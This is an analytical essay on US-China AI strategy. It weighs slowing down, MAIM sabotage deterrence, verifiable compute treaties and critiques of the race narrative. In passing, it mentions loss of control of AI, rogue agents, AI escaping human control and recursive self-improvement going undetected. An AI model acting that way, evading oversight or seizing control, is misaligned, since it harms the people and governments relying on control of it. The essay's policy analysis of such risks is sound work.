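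Altman added that competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness, and that slowing down did not mean stopping, according to 财联社's *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026). Taken literally, this is stricter than Amodei's position. OpenAI would have to hold back an unsafe model even if a Chinese company was about to overtake it, whereas Amodei thinks democracies have only limited time to slow down, and that time would have run out by then. OpenAI has paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards, but it hasn't yet had to do so when pausing would let a Chinese rival move ahead.

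The Trump administration rejected both versions. Curi and colleagues report that, four days before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, arguing that China would not join one. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump.

Parrack replies that the United States can slow down without giving up its main advantage, which is compute, and that a lead of a few months matters much less. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. On these figures, the American lab could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

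The United States as a whole would still have far more AI workers than China. If the US has nine times China's compute and China puts half of its compute into research, one American lab could match China's research compute with about 6% of the American total. That would leave the US with 17 times as much compute as China for everything else.

Parrack raises the possibility that China could pool its companies' chips while American companies couldn't. If one American lab had 3.5 times as much compute as each of four equal Chinese labs, the four together would still have slightly more. The US government might then have to let American companies pool their chips too, or at least coordinate their research.

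Parrack also argues that racing may save little time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A lead is also of little use if China can steal the models, and American labs are not on track to protect their models' weights from a determined government. They would therefore have to use some of the time gained by slowing down to improve security.

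### A world led by China

Amodei limits the slowdown because he thinks a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard quotes his two reasons. The first is that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. The second is that, if those projects avoided disaster, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI.

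The worst version of this fear is permanent authoritarian rule over much of the world. Other countries might be unable to resist a government with a decisive advantage in AI. If nobody could ever remove that government, most people would survive but lose their say in humanity's future, so some researchers consider this outcome almost as bad as extinction.

Amodei's argument about alignment is only partly convincing. Chinese models have had weaker safeguards in many tests, but the accident that helped persuade him to slow down happened at OpenAI. On the public record, American companies aren't clearly better at controlling their most advanced systems, although they disclose more of their failures.

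Bauschard mainly attacks the argument about domination. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. An advantage in cyberattacks would be dangerous if American systems couldn't detect or recover from them, but a higher position on a leaderboard wouldn't be. Drones require factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers as well as AI, so a better model doesn't automatically bring a stronger army. Bauschard finds it inconsistent to fear that AI will escape human control while assuming that China will keep control of it.

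Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. A country with better drones still couldn't safely invade the United States, which has thousands of warheads, some of them on submarines. To overcome that deterrent, the attacker would have to find the submarines or stop the missiles. AI might eventually help with either, but a lead of a few months is unlikely to be enough.

An American lead would also do little to prevent entrenched rule inside China, where the security services don't need the best models for surveillance. An American victory wouldn't rule out permanent rule by a small group either, because the people who control the winning system could be tempted to keep power for themselves.

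People who accept all this may still disagree about slowing down, because they weigh the two dangers differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that at full speed the world has a 15% chance of losing control of AI and a 5% chance of a decisive Chinese lead, and that slowing down changes these to 8% and 15%. Slowing down then lowers the chance of losing control by 7 points and raises the chance of a decisive Chinese lead by 10, so it is worthwhile only if such a lead would be less than 70% as bad as losing control. Someone who expects an authoritarian system to fall eventually, as many have, will consider a Chinese lead much less bad, relative to losing control, than someone who thinks AI would make such a system permanent.

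### Deter a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, doubt that a rival would let one country win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project, because they would suffer if it succeeded or if the country lost control of the AI. Governments that expect such sabotage have less reason to seek dominance.

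A country might first spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are already vulnerable to these attacks. To make the standoff stable, they want governments to tell each other what would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks because of a false suspicion. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to strengthen the American economy and armed forces against a cutoff of Taiwanese chips.

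A simple calculation shows which threats are believable. Let p be the chance, in a government's view, that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, q the chance that sabotage would prevent this, H the harm it expects if the rival succeeds, and C the expected cost of retaliation. Attacking makes sense if

p × q × H > C.

With H = 100, q = 0.5 and C = 20, the government would need to be more than 40% sure that its rival was close to success. If it could attack secretly and expected C to be only 5, 10% would be enough. If the rival protected its data centres so well that an open attack had only a 25% chance of working, the government would have to be more than 80% sure. Secret sabotage is therefore much more plausible than a missile strike, but a government might also launch it on weak evidence.

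A serious weakness of the plan is that advances in AI can be hard to detect. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a better training method may leave no outward sign, and recursive self-improvement could take place in a data centre that looks the same as before. China and the United States would both have to rely on spies.

Setting the threshold for an attack is just as difficult. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack, which is usually recognisable, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. Because AI improves gradually, rivals may not agree on when a normal commercial project has become a bid for dominance. By September 2026, several American companies were saying that AI helped to build its successors. Beijing does not appear to have responded with any public threat of sabotage, either because these developments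 were below its threshold or perhaps because it has no such policy.

An attack could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory. Even secret sabotage could cause accidental escalation, because a government could blame a rival when a training run fails for ordinary reasons, or mistake rogue agents for foreign hackers. Sabotage may also only gain time, because a company can restore saved copies of its model and buy new chips, and its researchers still know what they learned.

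Supporters of deterrence can reply that the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine about it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed the United States was close to AGI. Clear thresholds and inspections could make such a decision less hasty. Deterrence also doesn't need certainty, since a government may hold back if it thinks there is a fair chance of sabotage. This reply is a persuasive case for discussing thresholds in advance, but a weaker one for relying on sabotage as the main protection.

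The strategy also conflicts with Amodei's. A large American lead would give China more reason to attack. Better security at American labs would help preserve that lead, but it would also make Chinese sabotage less likely to succeed, which would weaken the threat that is supposed to restrain the United States.

### Agree on limits

*Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026) describes a deal that Altman proposed on 11 September and thought would fit on one page. The United States and China would set standards for development, testing, monitoring and alignment that a developer must meet before going further. The two countries or an international body would then check that everyone followed the rules and that neither country was gaining too much power. Altman thought that banning only recursive self-improvement would probably not be enough.

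*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that American officials had wanted a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate, but that both governments put AI on the agenda of a meeting about trade.

Lifland would go further than Altman. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate a slowdown for all countries. He thinks the pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing, while the US government tried to slow China down. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

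The strictest treaty proposals would postpone superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, possibly for decades. Their supporters accept serious drawbacks. The world would go without some useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and a body strong enough to enforce the ban could abuse its power.

A treaty needs a rule that both sides can check. One option is to stop a developer at a certain level of capability until it can show that its safeguards are good enough. But evaluators would find it difficult to judge the safeguards, and either government could dispute their conclusion. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A cap would limit safe and unsafe research alike, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can assess a safety argument.

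### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would probably begin with chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so governments could record each chip's serial number and owner when it leaves the factory. This registry would work much better for new chips than for old ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents, enough to hide several frontier training runs. China would have to declare its old chips, and inspectors would need other ways to find any it left out.

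Large data centres are easier to find because they use a lot of power and give off heat. Satellites can detect new buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity records can show when a site uses more power than its owner has declared. Inspectors could not tell from these signs what the chips were computing. A company could also spread a project across many small sites, although the slow connections between them would make training less efficient.

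To check that, an inspector could examine the record of a training run. Developers already save copies of a model as it trains. If a company kept these copies with the data and settings for each stage, an inspector could repeat a short stretch of training and see whether it produced the next saved copy. The inspector could do this on the company's premises, with a machine that reported only whether the results matched, so that the weights never left the building.

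Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose a country has declared 2 million chips and a company secretly uses 100,000 of them, or 5%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 60 chips at random and can always recognise the forbidden work, the chance that they miss it is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. But random checks can't reveal anything about undeclared chips.

Distinguishing research from ordinary use would be harder than finding a large training run, because the same chips can serve customers and run AI systems that do research. Amodei's embedded evaluators could tell the difference because they would know what a company's staff were doing. In an agreement with China, though, each government would worry that the other's evaluators were spies. Each country could instead appoint its own evaluators and exchange the results, but it would then have to trust evaluators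 who answer to the other government.

A fixed cap would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could stay under the cap and still build a system that would once have needed eight times the compute the cap allows. Negotiators would need to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction could reopen the dispute.

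Open-weight models are a gap in any such treaty. Governments could forbid new releases above a certain level, but they couldn't recall existing copies. Someone could also improve a downloaded model with far less compute than its developer needed, and inspectors might not detect the few chips involved.

### Why China might refuse or fail to comply

Many Chinese commentators see proposals to slow AI development as a way to keep China behind. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a response to Pachocki, argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down. It treats international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards as ways to write the industry's current ranking into law. It recommends that China build skill in AI safety and gain influence over standards in areas such as interpretability and open source.

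Amodei's essay strengthened this suspicion because he also asked the US government to stop selling powerful chips to China and to restrict the computing power it rents abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. The US adopted its own limits on rented compute two months later, which probably made the essay look to Beijing like a preview of American policy.

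In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept that China won't agree to stay permanently in second place. They conclude that the US must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat gives Beijing a reason to accept limits only if it believes that Washington would ease the chip controls in return.

A treaty's design could make agreement easier. If both countries froze their compute at present levels, the United States would keep its advantage of roughly seven or nine to one indefinitely, and China would almost certainly refuse. An equal cap on each developer's research would let Chinese companies catch up with American ones at the frontier, while the United States would keep its larger supply of chips for other uses, and with it an economic and military advantage. People who fear a Chinese lead would object that the cap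 removes the American margin of safety.

Beijing might also agree to the limit and then struggle to enforce it. Local leaders gain credit for innovation, the AI Plus policy rewards rapid adoption, and Chinese AI companies depend on growth abroad. A city that had subsidised a data centre would have little reason to report what ran there. The return of CFC-11 in foam-making showed that companies can evade a national ban for years. But frontier training involves far fewer companies, so they would be easier to watch.

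Some advocates would involve more countries from the start. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, and eventually a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards. This addresses Beijing's complaint about exclusive clubs, but Washington rejects global governance.

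Smaller steps need much less agreement. Under the incident channel that the two governments approved in September, neither has to reveal its research or slow down. Shared reports of serious accidents could also make later agreements easier. A government that learns of several near-disasters in both countries may decide that the danger outweighs the gain from rushing, and it would know that its rival had seen the same evidence. This won't work if each side shares only the reports that make its own companies look careful.

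### Reject the race premise

Some critics think the other strategies are based on a story that American companies and their supporters promoted. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI turned into concern about China in particular. The US government then tried to help American companies reach AGI while slowing China down, most visibly through the chip controls of October 2022. The article argues that the advantages China would supposedly gain from AGI remained unspecified.

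In a January 2025 Wall Street Journal opinion article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, urged the new administration to combine faster AI development with strong export controls. That December, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up.

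Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, gave $55 million in 2019 to help found CSET, the Georgetown centre that studies China's military AI. Critics see such grants as a way for people worried about AI to gain influence over China policy. But funding is not evidence that the research is wrong, and CSET's findings about the Chinese military are based on procurement documents that others can read.

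Government bodies also took up the idea of a race. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The precedent is partly discouraging. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but the project continued after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having one.

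Companies benefit from the story of a race with China, since it supports public investment and weakens the case for regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself. A company might exaggerate Chinese competition to avoid rules, or exaggerate danger to get rules that hold back its rivals. But Anthropic has given up business by refusing to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese ones, wherever they are located, which is some evidence that it believes what it says about China.

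The events of September 2026 better support the critics. When AI executives asked to slow down, Bessent answered that the United States must stay ahead of China, the same kind of argument Amodei had made 20 months earlier. Bessent may have reached this view independently of the companies, but the case still shows that an argument for hurrying can be hard to withdraw once a government has accepted it.

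In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to cooperate. They warn of war and loss of control, and also that the few people who commanded a superintelligence could use it against their own country's democracy. A government that accepts the case for racing should therefore fear the consequences of winning as well as losing.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect AI to bring one sudden and total victory. It is weaker against people who expect many smaller advantages in trade, cyberattacks and weapons, because a government could pursue those without risking superintelligence.

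People who think the competition is real reply that China's efforts don't depend on what Americans say. In 2017, before most of this lobbying, the State Council set its goal of leading the world in AI. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company is aiming for superintelligence, Chinese models trail American ones by months, and the Chinese military is asking suppliers for AI in every domain of warfare. Bauschard, who calls the race argument more asserted than proved, still thinks the United States needs enough AI to defend itself and deter attack.

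This reply shows that the two countries compete, but not that they are racing to superintelligence. The Chinese government can want better factories, drones and chatbots without having organised a national project to be the first to build AGI. The US government could respond by protecting its networks and buying better drones, neither of which requires American companies to shorten their safety tests.

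### The facts each strategy needs

The strategies fail for different reasons, so evidence that weakens one may leave another untouched.

| Strategy | Size of the lead | Chinese intentions | Ability to verify | Control of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead and spend it on safety | Long enough to cover the slowdown: a year or two for Amodei, many years for Lifland | Matters most if the lead runs out and China keeps going | Needed at American companies, plus good intelligence on Chinese progress | Important for misuse, since a lead at the frontier doesn't stop people using older open models |
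| Deter a bid for dominance | Not essential, but a large lead gives the rival more reason to attack | Beijing must fear sabotage and be willing to hold back | Essential for recognising a bid for dominance and avoiding false alarms | Sabotage can't remove copies that people have already downloaded |
| Agree on limits | Less important if the limits bind both sides, though it affects who accepts which terms | Beijing must prefer shared limits to catching up freely, and enforce them at home | Essential for chips, data centres and training runs | Needed for new releases; existing copies remain outside the treaty |
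| Reject the race premise | Matters little if being first brings no decisive advantage | China must not be making an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first | Useful for confirming that neither side is secretly racing | Still needed, because misuse doesn't depend on a race |
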